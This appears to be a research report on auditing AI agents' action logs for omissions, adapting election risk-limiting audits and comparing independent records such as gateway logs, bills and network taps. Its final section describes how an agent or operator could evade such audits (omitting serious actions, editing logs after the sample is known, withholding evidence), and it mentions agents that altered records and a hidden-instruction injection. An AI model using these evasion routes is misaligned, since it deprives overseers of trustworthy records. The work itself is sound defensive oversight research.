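A hand count of every ballot gives election officials a manifest that doesn't depend on the machines. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16.1 million ballots. The machines already report exact batch sizes, but officials can't simply trust those figures. Fuller and colleagues test them against rough sizes that officials can trust, which come from weighing or measuring the stacks of paper.

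Officials first compare every reported size with the rough estimate and stop if any is too far off. In the main simulations, this step guarantees that no batch size is wrong by more than 10%. Officials then draw batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be chosen, and count the ballots in them by hand. If every count agrees closely with the reported size, badly reported batches probably hold only a small share of the ballots. The rough estimates limit how wrong those batches can be, so the total error must be small too. The audit allows for this error by using a smaller margin and reserves part of the risk limit for the chance that the hand counts missed a problem.

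The table gives the modelled results for California at a 3% margin. Direct ballot selection starts from a paper ballot and its printed identifier.

| Audit | Ballots counted to test the manifest | Sample with an exact manifest | Sample with a tested manifest | Total time falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 21,000 | 263 | 836 | 438 |
| Polling | 189,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 27 |
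| Direct ballot selection | 284,000 | 69,000 | 94,000 | 10 |

The auditors need larger samples because they have a smaller margin to work with, but they save far more time on counting than the larger samples add. The comparison audit gains most because it examines so few ballots that preparing the manifest was nearly all of the work. That audit now takes about 32 hours in total.

The method could also work for a gateway that files its records by hour, if the auditor had a trusted rough count for each hour. The number of outgoing connections at a network switch might provide this count. Traffic volume would be a poor guide, because one large attachment can contain more data than a thousand short messages.

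Suppose the rough counts guarantee that no hour has over 10% more actions than the gateway lists. If the wrongly listed hours make up less than 2.5% of the list, fewer than 100 actions can be missing, since 10% of 2.5% of 40,000 is 100. To show that the share is below 2.5% with a 1% risk of error, the auditor draws 182 hours, with busier hours more likely to be drawn, and counts their actions from stored network traffic. If every count agrees with the list, the auditor deducts 100 actions as before and has a 4% risk of error left for checking the log itself. The auditor then needs 1,286 clean checks of the log instead of 1,197. An hour that the gateway lists as empty can never be drawn, so only the rough count can show that it had actions.

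### When a total is enough

According to Fuller and colleagues, a comparison audit needs even less, just an upper bound on the total number of ballots. The auditors draw from the machine's records and look for each one's matching ballot. If there are at least as many records as ballots, any ballot without a record leaves some record without a ballot, and the auditors can draw that record.

An auditor could use the same argument on a log if nobody kept a list of the agent's actions but a trusted counter showed that there were at most 40,000. Say the log has 39,950 entries. If each corresponds to a different real action, the log omits at most 50. For it to omit 200, at least 150 of the entries would have to be fabrications or duplicates. So the auditor draws entries from the log and traces each one to evidence of a separate action, such as a delivered email. If 797 checks are all clean, the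 auditor can rule out 150 or more bad entries at a 5% risk limit.

Sampling the log cannot expose an omission on its own, but it works here because the number of actions comes from a source outside the log. The auditor still needs evidence for each sampled entry and has to be sure that no two entries refer to the same action.

### One log entry for several actions

The opposite fault, in which several actions match one entry, can mislead an auditor who starts from the action list. Fuller and colleagues describe an extreme case for elections. Every ballot with the same votes carries the same identifier, and the machine has one correct record for each pattern of votes. Any ballot the auditors pick will match a record, even if a cheat has filled the rest of the records with invented votes.

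In the log example, suppose the agent sent 200 pairs of nearly identical emails and the log has one entry for each pair. The log omits 200 emails and should fail, but each of the 400 emails matches an entry if the auditor looks at it alone. The auditor might notice the problem if the sample includes both emails in a pair. With 598 checks, the chance of that is about (598 ÷ 40,000)², or 0.02%, for a particular pair, and only about 4% for at least one of the 200 pairs.

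To have a 95% chance of drawing both members of at least one pair, the auditor would need a sample of about

n ≈ N × √(3 ÷ D)

where *N* is the number of actions and *D* is the number of pairs. This gives about 4,900 checks, or 408 hours. If the share of pairs stays the same, the sample grows with the square root of the number of actions. An agent with 4 million actions and 20,000 such pairs would need about 49,000 checks, although 598 would still be enough for ordinary omissions. The same square root explains why direct ballot selection needs such large samples in California. With an exact manifest, comparing the votes takes about 6,000 ballots, but the search for repeated identifiers takes 69,000.

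One-to-one matching avoids the larger sample. After matching a sampled action to an entry, the auditor searches the gateway's list for any other action that fits the entry equally well. If there is one, the auditor uses a rule fixed before the draw to assign the entry to one action. For example, if the rule assigns it to the earlier of two emails, the later one counts as omitted. Each of the 200 hidden omissions then has the same chance of being found, and 598 checks are enough again. The search adds time to each check, but software can do most of it.

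*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in bills for language model calls. In the services it studies, a broker passes an agent's calls to a model provider and later bills the user. A dishonest broker can replace the receipt for one call with a copy of the receipt for another. Every receipt on the bill is genuine and the total adds up, but the bill charges for one call twice and omits the other. Du and colleagues therefore require exactly one receipt for each call that the provider accepted, and none for any other call. The broker and the provider both sign a handoff for each call, and either can send its copy directly to the auditor, who can then detect a call missing from the bill.

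### Records that could serve as the action list

An ideal action list has one item for every action, and the agent cannot act without adding to it. A collection of signed receipts may not meet this standard. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The agent's owner can later query a log for all the receipts with a given reference. The log's operator could omit a receipt, or the owner could query the wrong log, and verifying the returned receipts would not reveal that any were missing.

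The table compares five records that a firm might already have.

| Record | What it counts | What it can miss | What it gives the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway sequence numbers | Requests through one gateway | Other routes, and operations inside a script | An exact count if every action is a separate request through the gateway |
| Session register | Times that someone started the agent | Sessions started elsewhere | An upper bound if each session has an enforced limit on actions |
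| Model-call count | Calls to one model provider | Calls to other models, and scripts that keep running without a model | An upper bound if each call can lead to only a fixed number of actions |
| Token bill | Text that the provider charges for | The same as a model-call count | At best a very loose upper bound |
| Issued permissions | Permissions granted to the agent | Actions taken without permission | An upper bound if each permission works once and nothing happens without one |

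In the running example, an upper bound is useful only if it exceeds the number of listed actions by fewer than 200. Most of these records give much higher bounds.

Gateway sequence numbers are the closest equivalent to a ballot manifest. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording multi-agent systems, puts recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation of work. Each recorder numbers its entries separately for each channel, so a lost record leaves a gap in the sequence. An auditor can treat the gap as a phantom, so if record 17,256 is missing, its number can still be drawn, and the auditor then counts it as an omission.

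Records lost from the end of the sequence leave no gap in the numbering. If the last 50 of 40,000 records disappear, the highest surviving number is 39,950, and someone has to estimate how many records followed it, as Theodoro points out. A separate copy of the counter's final value would solve this. The sequence may also include requests that only read data. The auditor has to exclude these if only changes and outgoing data count as actions.

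The more serious problem is that the numbered requests don't list every action. *HANSARD*'s guarantee covers only the channels that have a recorder, and even on those channels, one request can contain many actions. In Theodoro's experiment with the batch tool, about 86% of the agent's 1,283 actions went through scripts, and the gateway recorded each script as one call.

A session register resembles a poll book, except that a session can include any number of actions, whereas a voter casts one ballot. In one of Theodoro's test conditions, runs of 24 sessions contained between 316 and 353 actions. That range is narrow enough for a rough estimate but doesn't set a limit. If the harness stops each session after 25 actions, 2,000 sessions can contain at most 50,000 actions, 10,000 more than are on the gateway's list. The register is more useful for finding whole sessions that left nothing in the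 log.

The number of model calls is only a rough guide to the number of actions, because one reply may request several actions or none. If the harness carries out at most one action per reply, the number of calls is an upper bound on the actions the model requested directly. But many calls only read data or plan the next step, so an agent might make 100,000 calls to take 40,000 actions. In Du and colleagues' design, the user signs an authorisation that limits the number of calls in advance. The auditor can check the number of calls against this limit, but can count only calls that appear in the evidence. A script the agent has already started can also keep acting without new calls.

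A token bill is less direct evidence of how many actions an agent took. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and an action can take 20 of them or several thousand. If a month's bill covers 20 million output tokens and the shortest possible tool call takes 20, the bill shows only that the agent made at most a million tool calls.

The bill may also be wrong. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that only the provider sees how the model generated its answer, so a dishonest provider could report the same words as more tokens than the model produced. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines a bigger opportunity to overcharge, since users pay for reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. Such overcharging would make the upper bound even looser, but the bound would still hold.

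Permissions are closer to actions, but one permission can cover several actions, and some permissions go unused. In the email policy that Zhao uses as an example, a person can approve a batch of documents for one recipient with a single permission. In the same example, the agent sends an email after a user confirms it in the chat window, although the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for it. An auditor who sampled from the list of permissions could never draw that email, even though an audit should find actions like it.

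Zhao suggests having the mail gateway check for a permission before it delivers each email. If each permission also worked only once, the number of permissions would be an upper bound on the emails sent through the gateway. The auditor could then draw the sample from the gateway's list and use the number of permissions to calculate the most actions that could be missing from it. With 40,000 listed actions and 40,100 permissions, at most 100 actions could be missing, and 1,197 clean checks would be enough. But the bound wouldn't cover an email the agent sent through a private account, without using the gateway or asking for permission. Zhao accepts that no comparison of records can rule out an action that bypassed all of them.

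## Records kept by someone other than the agent

The gateway's list is useful because the agent does not write it. Zhao proves how much depends on this, using a model in which the agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may sign them. Zhao assumes that they can leave out actions but never record one that didn't happen. Zhao also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the agent's team can't alter or forge those records.

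An auditor checks a claim against the records using a rule that returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two possible histories leave the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. This is Zhao's main lemma, and the earlier example of emails *a*, *b* and *c* is a case of it.

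If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever support the claim that every action followed the policy. A sound rule can't support the claim when it is false. If the claim is true, there is another possible history that differs only in one extra forbidden action, which the agent leaves out of its log. The claim is false in that history but the records are the same, so by the lemma the verdict has to be "undecidable".

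Zhao doesn't cover sampling, but the argument extends to it. If two histories leave the same records, an auditor who samples from those records is equally likely to pass the log in either case. Suppose 200 actions can happen without appearing in any independent record. An audit that passes complete logs 95% of the time will then also pass logs that omit those 200 actions 95% of the time. To pass only 5% of those incomplete logs, the audit would have to fail 95% of complete logs too. Sampling reduces the number of actions the auditor has to check, but the gateway still has to record nearly all of them.

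### What signatures and hash chains add

A hash chain reveals later changes to a log's entries but not entries that were never written. Zhao proves that signatures and a checkpoint held by an outsider can't reveal those missing entries either, because they cover only the entries that the firm submits. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

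*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a well-developed version of such a log and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The software groups entries into batches, computes one digest that commits to the whole batch, and publishes it on a public blockchain. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering of entries, and every attempt to show different versions of the log to different people, with no false alarms. Publishing the digests for 100,000 entries cost $2.30. If an attacker takes over the machine that runs the agent, the design still protects the entries already published, but it can't guarantee that new ones are true.

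These tools can still help with a sampling audit, because the firm's log has to be final before the auditor draws the sample. The firm could publish the digest, and the auditor would then draw 598 actions from the gateway's list and ask the firm for each one's log entry, with proof that the digest covers it. An action counts as omitted if the firm can't produce its entry. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, every entry has its own decryption key, so the auditor could read the 598 entries without being able to read the rest.

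Public logs of the certificates that verify websites' identities come closer to enforcing completeness. Under Certificate Transparency, the companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, which return a signed promise to include each one. Major browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without these promises, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Auditors can collect the promises from websites and check that the logs include the promised certificates. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a proposal for messages between agents of different firms, cites a 2021 design by Dirksen and colleagues for auditing these promises and checking the logs against one another.

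A mail gateway could enforce logging in the same way, by refusing to deliver an agent's email unless it carries a signed promise from the log. If the log had no entry for a delivered email, the promise would be evidence of the omission. The method works only for actions that must pass through such a gateway.

### Why one exception can settle a claim

A single action can contradict a claim about all of an agent's actions, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every one. Zhao gives the example of a claim that a person approved every email with an attachment that a document agent sent outside the firm in March. Three parties keep the relevant records. The agent writes its log, an authorization server run by the identity team records each permission, and the mail gateway records each delivery.

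For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded a user's permission four seconds before delivery. That email met the policy, but the claim about March remains open until the auditor has matched every other delivery. For the email mentioned earlier, a user gave confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no record of permission. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim, whatever the other records show.

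No surviving record contains permission for a third email, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao judges this email "undecidable" because the permission may have existed.

The gateway lists the fourth email described earlier, but the agent's signed log does not. A person using the agent's account may have sent it, so the server's lack of a permission for it does not by itself contradict the claim about approval. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. If the agent sent the fourth email, that email would contradict both the claim about approval and any claim that the log contains every email. If a person sent it, the auditor would still have to match the other deliveries and establish that no email could bypass the gateway.

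Zhao's assumptions leave out several practical problems. Gateways lose records too. Agents can fabricate entries, so a log entry may not prove that an action happened. If the gateway team works for the same firm as the agent's team, a manager could direct both. The proofs also establish only the minimum an auditor needs, which may not be enough.

### How election auditors check the evidence first

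In 2004, voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost more than 4,000 votes because of a programming error. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) reports that nobody could recover the votes and that the loss cast doubt on the result of a statewide election. No sampling method could have helped, because there was nothing to compare with the machines' records.

Computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed the principle of software independence to rule out such systems. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. It is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. Hand-marked paper ballots can meet both standards because the voter makes the record, so a fault in the counting software doesn't change it. Similarly, a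 fault in an agent's harness must not cause an undetectable omission from the log.

*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) defines the principle mathematically and finds that it guarantees less than it seems to. Whether a system qualifies depends on which checks are available, so it might qualify only because of a test that nobody can afford or that the law doesn't require. Read literally, the original definition also admits a system that rejects every result, since it sets no penalty for false alarms. Being able to detect a fault also doesn't ensure that anyone will look for it, so even an excellent gateway log doesn't protect a firm if nobody compares it with the agent's log.

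A second record also doesn't help much if the same system produces both. Some voting machines print a paper ballot from the voter's touchscreen choices, and voters are supposed to check the printout. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) cites an experiment in which only 7% of voters noticed that the machine had changed one of their votes. At that rate, if a hacked machine altered 5% of ballots, 4.65% would be altered without the voter noticing, and about 1 voter in 285 would complain, with no way to prove it. An audit that treats the printouts as correct would confirm the altered result.

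Many monitoring dashboards for AI agents have a similar weakness. An outside company may run the dashboard, but if the harness sends it the events, any action the harness fails to report will be missing from both the dashboard and the log. Comparing the two records will not reveal the omission. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same limit in a report on auditing voting systems. Once voters have left, no audit can detect votes that the system recorded wrongly but consistently.

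Officials should carry out a compliance audit before a risk-limiting audit, to test whether the paper trail can be trusted as evidence. In Appel and Stark's version, they check that the cast, spoiled and unused ballots add up to the number sent to each polling place, and that no polling place returned more ballots than it has signatures in its poll book. They also inspect seals, custody records and video of the storage rooms. If the paper trail is unreliable, no procedure can limit the risk of confirming a wrong result, and a full hand count could replace a correct result with a wrong one.

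Benaloh and colleagues recommend declaring no result if an election fails its compliance audit. An election fails if officials can't find strong evidence that staff followed the procedures, even if there is no sign of a breach. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) propose combining software-independent voting systems, compliance audits and risk-limiting audits, so that an election either produces strong evidence for its result or ends with an admission that the evidence is not convincing. They argue that regulators could then test voting equipment less strictly and focus more on the evidence it produces.

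In the running example, a compliance audit of the gateway would come before the 598 checks. The auditor would find out who can edit or delete the gateway's records, whether it had any outages during the month, and whether any of the agent's passwords or keys work without the gateway. The auditor could also send test actions and see whether the gateway lists them. If it lists all 1,197 tests sent at random times, the auditor can rule out, at a 5% risk limit, that it loses 0.25% or more of actions like them. Software can send the tests, so this takes little work. But the tests cover only the routes the auditor knows about, and the 5% risk is added to the risk from checking the log, unless the auditor splits one risk limit between the two.

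### Comparing the available records

A firm can often choose among several independent records. The table compares who writes each one, what it can show, who could keep an action out of it, and how much private information it exposes.

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | Who could suppress an entry | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Usually the firm's IT team | Actions that pass through the gateway | Gateway administrators, or an agent with another route | High if it keeps contents, lower if it keeps digests |
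| Authorization server log | Usually the firm's identity team | Permissions | Server administrators | Moderate: who approved what |
| Stored model calls | The model provider | Actions that the model requested | The provider, or an operator who uses another model | Very high: prompts, documents and replies |
| Counterparty records | The recipient, bank or retailer | Actions that reached that party | The counterparty | High: other people's dealings |
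| End state | The system that the agent changed | Changes that are still there | Anyone who can write to the system, perhaps including the agent | Depends on the data |
| Bills | The company selling the service | Total paid use | The seller | Low |
| Network capture | Whoever controls the tap | Traffic on the tapped lines | The tap's owner, or anyone with another line out | Low for digests, very high for contents |
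| Power measurement | An inspector with a probe | The kind of computing under way | The inspector, or an operator who corrupts the baseline | Low |
| Hardware attestation | A security chip in the machine | Which software the machine loaded | An operator who acts from another machine | Low |

#### Gateways and authorization servers

For emails and web requests, a gateway's log is usually the best of these records because it has a separate entry for each request. The recorders in *HANSARD* add some protection. They are not agents, they keep their signing keys in protected hardware, and the content they record cannot influence them. The last property matters because an email could contain instructions meant to manipulate an AI monitor that reads it.

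A gateway that stores every message creates a second copy of the firm's correspondence. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the audit needs and limiting who can see them and for how long. In the teaching case, the gateway computes a digest of each attachment, which is enough to check that the agent logged the same file. If the agent's log also contains the digest, software can match many of the emails that a person would otherwise spend five minutes each checking.

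An authorization server is less useful for finding omissions because it records permissions, which may be much older than the actions. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 without buying it, but buys one using access the user approved weeks earlier. The server would have no new entry for the purchase. Its log is more useful for checking whether someone had authorized an action that the auditor found elsewhere.

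#### The model provider's stored calls

If the agent uses a model through a commercial service, the provider receives every prompt and produces every reply. A stored reply shows the tool calls the model requested, including those the harness never ran. In the SWE-agent case described earlier, the provider's copy of the reply would contain the three rejected calls that the saved log leaves out.

A stored tool call shows only that the agent requested an action, since the harness may refuse the request or the tool may fail. An auditor could use the stored calls to find actions worth investigating, and then look elsewhere for evidence that they took place.

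The provider's copy is also among the most sensitive records on the list, because it can contain whole documents the agent read. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Of the twenty methods Ansari reviews for governing the use of AI models, fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready to use only if the firm deploying the model cooperates. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has no outside provider to keep a record.

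#### Counterparties

The recipient of an action often has the best evidence that it took effect. A bank knows whether a payment arrived, and an agent can't delete the bank's record. But each party sees only its own part. In Luitel's shirt example, the retailer has the order, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate without connecting the purchase to the task. The retailer may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order.

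Luitel suggests attaching a random task reference to every request, which each company would store with its own record. This would let an auditor match records quickly. It would also let companies link a person's activity across services, so Luitel recommends making the reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for investigating failures in groups of agents, describes an older system called PeerReview, in which the sender and recipient of a message both keep records. Each computer signs all its messages into a tamper-evident log, which other computers audit. PeerReview can tie a detected fault to the computer responsible, and an honest computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. If an agent omitted a message from its log, the recipient's signed copy could expose the omission. The audits would miss a message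 that both agents left out, or an action that involved no message to anyone else.

#### The end state of the affected system

An auditor can also compare a database or file system before and after the agent worked on it. Every lasting change should have a log entry. In Theodoro's study, reliable estimates of how many actions were missing from every log depended on this kind of record. With only the two telemetry logs, the estimate's interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs.

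The end state doesn't show actions that only read data, and it may not show an email or a payment. If the agent created a file and then deleted it, or changed the same field twice, the comparison would miss at least one action. An agent with permission to write to the system could also reverse a change before anyone looked. Frequent snapshots reduce these problems but give the auditor more private data to handle.

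#### Bills and computing records

Bills contain too little detail about individual actions to test a log closely, but they can reveal activity that the firm has not declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other information that computing providers already collect for business reasons, such as hours of chip use, power draw and network bandwidth. If the log is empty for a weekend when the agent's account used 200 chip-hours, someone should find out why. However, a few unlogged emails would barely change the total chip-hours.

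#### Network captures

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every line between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute digests of all the data that passes and send only those digests to an inspector, while the operator stores the data itself. The inspector later picks digests at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that nothing except digests leaves through the inspector's line. Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it, and estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

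The sampling formula is the same as for the log audit. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. But an agent's actions may be a tiny share of that traffic. If 200 unlogged emails each had one record among 40 million, the inspector would need about 600,000 challenges for a 95% chance of drawing one of them. An auditor would first have to separate the agent's traffic from everything else.

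The taps also don't record activity that stays inside the data centre, such as a change to an internal database. They can't rule out a hidden transmitter or an untapped cable, so someone has to guard the building.

#### Power measurements

The electric current a chip draws depends on what it is computing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson fitted a detector only to work the operator had declared, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and then tested it on hidden training. The detector detected all 188 training sessions run between requests, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

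Hardware monitoring can't show whether an agent sent an email, because the model does much the same computing whether it writes an email or a summary. It can help a log audit find undeclared use of a machine, but only if that use looks different from the declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power measurements alone can't even distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

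Kimpson's most relevant result for auditors shows how an independent record can fail. The detector needs a baseline recording of permitted work. If the baseline left out a permitted activity, the detector raised constant alarms, which the inspector would notice. But adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold stopped the detector from catching one kind of hidden training, without causing any alarms on declared work.

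Testing the detector on ordinary training would not have exposed this, because the detector still flagged over 99% of it. Test actions sent to a gateway could mislead an auditor in the same way if they look more ordinary than the actions the gateway drops. The test actions should include awkward cases, such as large attachments, messages sent during busy periods and requests that arrive during a restart.

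#### Hardware attestation

Many computers contain a security chip that stores digests of the software being loaded and signs them with its own key. In hardware attestation, an outsider compares these digests with approved values to find out whether the machine is running the software its owner claims. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes combining attestation with an agent's action records. The chip signs a digest of an action's outcome together with a fresh random number from the checker, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

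Sokolov tried this on an emulated chip. The checking software accepted a genuine record and detected a swapped model, an old signature and a forged outcome. The test shows that the protocol works, but an emulated chip provides no real hardware protection. Sokolov also points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip's maker and to whoever checks the measurements.

Attestation can show where an existing record came from, but not whether a record is missing. It could help indirectly if the approved harness always writes an entry before it acts and no other software has the passwords or keys needed to act. Even then, approved software can have faults. OPA, the policy program described earlier, would pass attestation while losing events.

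### When two records disagree

If two parties keep rival records, an auditor can sometimes decide between them with very few checks. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) develops this idea for disputed elections. Each candidate may submit a table of how every ballot should be read. Two tables that give different winners must disagree about at least one ballot. The auditors draw only from the ballots on which the tables disagree and reject a table if more than half of the ballots drawn contradict it.

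An ordinary audit needs a large sample in a close race because errors are rare among all the ballots. Here the auditors draw only ballots that at least one table has wrong, so the number of checks doesn't depend on the margin. With two tables and five draws in each direction, they check at most ten ballots. If the honest table contains mistakes, its error rate has to be less than a quarter of the margin it shows.

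The method works only if at least one table is honestly made and nearly correct. The auditors must also know the total number of ballots, and they exclude any table that lists a different number. A candidate therefore can't add invented ballots to a table without leaving out real ones that the other table includes. If officials can't produce a ballot, the auditors don't count that against either table, because whoever holds the ballots might be hiding it. Hiding ballots can, at worst, leave the audit without a result.

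Suppose software compares the firm's log with the gateway's list and finds 200 emails that only the gateway recorded. The firm replies that employees sent them from the agent's account. If the agent sent either all of the emails or none of them, checking one is enough to tell which. For example, the model provider may have a stored reply in which the agent asked to send that email. If the agent sent only 90% of them, a majority of five randomly chosen emails will still be the agent's over 99% of the time.

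But the saving is much less useful for a log audit. To find the disagreements, someone first has to match the two records in full, which takes 3,333 hours in the running example and is the work sampling was meant to avoid. If the records share identifiers, software can do the matching, but then a person can check all 200 disputed emails in about 17 hours. Checking them all is better, because the auditor needs to know how many actions the log omits. If the gateway is right about 90% of the disputed emails, the log omits 180 and is within the tolerance of 200, but the election method would have rejected it after a handful of checks.

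The other conditions are also hard to meet. Election officials usually know how many ballots there are, but often nobody knows how many actions an agent took. If someone did, they could find that a log was 200 entries short by counting its entries, without any sampling. Comparing two records also can't reveal actions missing from both.

Elections also have losing candidates, who have a strong motive to look for mistakes in the official record. A gateway team employed by the same firm has little to gain from proving that the firm's log is incomplete. A customer disputing a payment has a motive but sees only a few of the agent's actions. Fuller and colleagues warn that candidates with less money may be unable to prepare a rival table, and most customers would have the same difficulty challenging a firm's log.

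## Omission by an agent or operator that expects an audit

The sample sizes calculated above apply whether omissions are accidental or deliberate. Every set of 594 actions is equally likely to be the sample, so the chance of drawing an omission depends only on how many actions were omitted, not on which ones. Even a firm that knows the tolerance, the sample size and the method can't choose 200 omissions that would pass the audit more than 5% of the time.

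This guarantee holds only if the gateway lists the omitted actions, nobody changes the log once the sample is known, and the auditor sees the evidence for every action drawn. Someone who wants to defeat the audit can try to break one of these conditions, or can stay under the tolerance by omitting only a few actions that matter.

### What the agent and the operator can each do

Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records and hid changes they had made to code. An agent that leaves an action out of its log does so while it works, using whatever access its tools provide. It might be hiding a shortcut that would lower its reward in training, or pursuing an aim its user never gave it. It may know little about the audit beyond what its instructions and training contain.

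The operator, the team that runs the agent and its harness, has much more access than the agent, and more time. It decides which routes pass through the gateway and how long to keep evidence, and it can edit the log weeks later, once it knows which actions have become embarrassing. It may also want to hide something that the agent did not try to hide. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks about an incident involving a group of its agents and chose not to disclose it, until two outside researchers found the traces.

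*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's omission from an operator's in its analysis of an agent that checks invoices. In one fault, text hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent leave out an exception it should have reported. In another, an operator rewrites the list of exceptions afterwards. A tamper-evident log always exposes the rewrite, but there is only some probability of finding the exception that the agent never reported.

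### Omissions among the most serious actions

Someone who wants to hide a payment needs to omit only that payment from the log, not 199 emails as well. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) note in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that random audits are weak at detecting a handful of bad items. In the running example, 594 checks have only a 7% chance of finding at least one of five unlogged payments.

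The auditor can address this by sampling according to severity. Suppose 1,000 of the 40,000 actions are serious, such as payments and emails containing personal data. The auditor checks all 1,000 and fails the log if any is missing. For the other 39,000, the auditor keeps the 0.5% tolerance, which is 195 omissions, and 594 clean checks are enough. The audit now takes 1,594 checks, or about 133 hours instead of 50. It checks all five unlogged payments, whereas the same number of checks spread at random over all 40,000 actions would have only an 18% chance of finding any of them.

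The auditor should judge how serious an action was from facts that the gateway or the bank recorded itself, such as the amount, the recipient and whether there was an attachment. An omitted action has no log entry, and so no label from the agent. Even if the agent attached labels to its requests as it sent them, a payment it called routine would have only a 1.5% chance of selection. If the gateway's record has too little detail to show how serious an action was, the auditor can put that action in the group to check in full.

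If every payment of $10,000 or more counts as serious, someone can stay below the boundary by making several payments of $9,900. Weighted sampling, which the method for company accounts mentioned earlier also uses, removes the advantage of splitting payments. Suppose the month's payments total $20 million and the log should fail if unlogged payments total $100,000, or 0.5%. The auditor picks a dollar at random from the $20 million, checks whether the payment it belongs to was logged, and repeats this 598 times. If $100,000 is unlogged, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding an unlogged payment, whether the money went out in one payment or a hundred. The amounts must again come from the bank or the gateway.

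### Fixing the log before the draw

If the firm sees the sample while it can still edit the log, it needs to add only the missing entries that the auditor will look for. If the log omits 200 actions, a sample of 594 would include about three of them. The firm could add those three entries, pass the audit and leave out the other 197. A larger sample would hardly help, since even with 5,000 checks the firm would need to add only 25 entries.

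This is why the firm must commit to the contents of its log before the draw. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol for doing so with data the holder wants to keep private. The holder computes a digest of each item, signs the list of digests and registers it with several independent servers. The random choice comes from a beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The signed list includes the beacon's current round, and the number published two rounds later determines the sample. A server must reject a list that arrives too late and may not substitute a later round.

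In 630 trials with three servers, some of them with deliberate delays, every accepted list used the correct round. The protocol prevents backdating if at least one of the required servers is honest and the beacon operators who collude are too few to control its output. It also needs little computing time, as preparing the digests for 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds.

A log auditor would need to change one part of the protocol, which draws from the items that the holder registered. Applied directly to a log, it would select log entries rather than actions. Instead, the firm should register its log, and the gateway team its list, before the same beacon round. The beacon's number would then select actions from the gateway's list.

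Registering a digest every hour gives more protection against the operator than registering one at the end of the month. If the operator decided in the third week to hide a payment made in the first week, the payment would already be in the log, and if the operator removed it, the log would no longer match the digest. To avoid a mismatch, the operator would have to know which actions it would later want to hide and leave them out before the next hourly digest was registered.

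### Withheld evidence and repeated draws

Once the log is fixed, a firm can still claim to have lost the records for some sampled actions. If the auditor accepts this and draws replacements, a firm with 200 omissions could report each one as lost whenever it was sampled, and no sample size would expose the omissions. The earlier rule of counting missing evidence as an omission prevents this, and Karamuk and colleagues apply the same rule to any selected item that the holder doesn't reveal.

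The rule has to apply even if the gateway team lost the evidence and the agent's operator had nothing to do with it. If an innocent explanation could remove an action from the count, a manager in charge of both teams would have a reason to arrange one. The auditor can report the cause separately.

A firm could also withhold entire audits. It might register many slightly different copies of the log, look at the sample drawn for each, and show the auditor only the best result. A log with 200 omissions has a 5% chance of passing one draw, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor sees 100 of the 1,000. The chance of escaping detection rises from 35% with one draw to 88% with five hidden draws.

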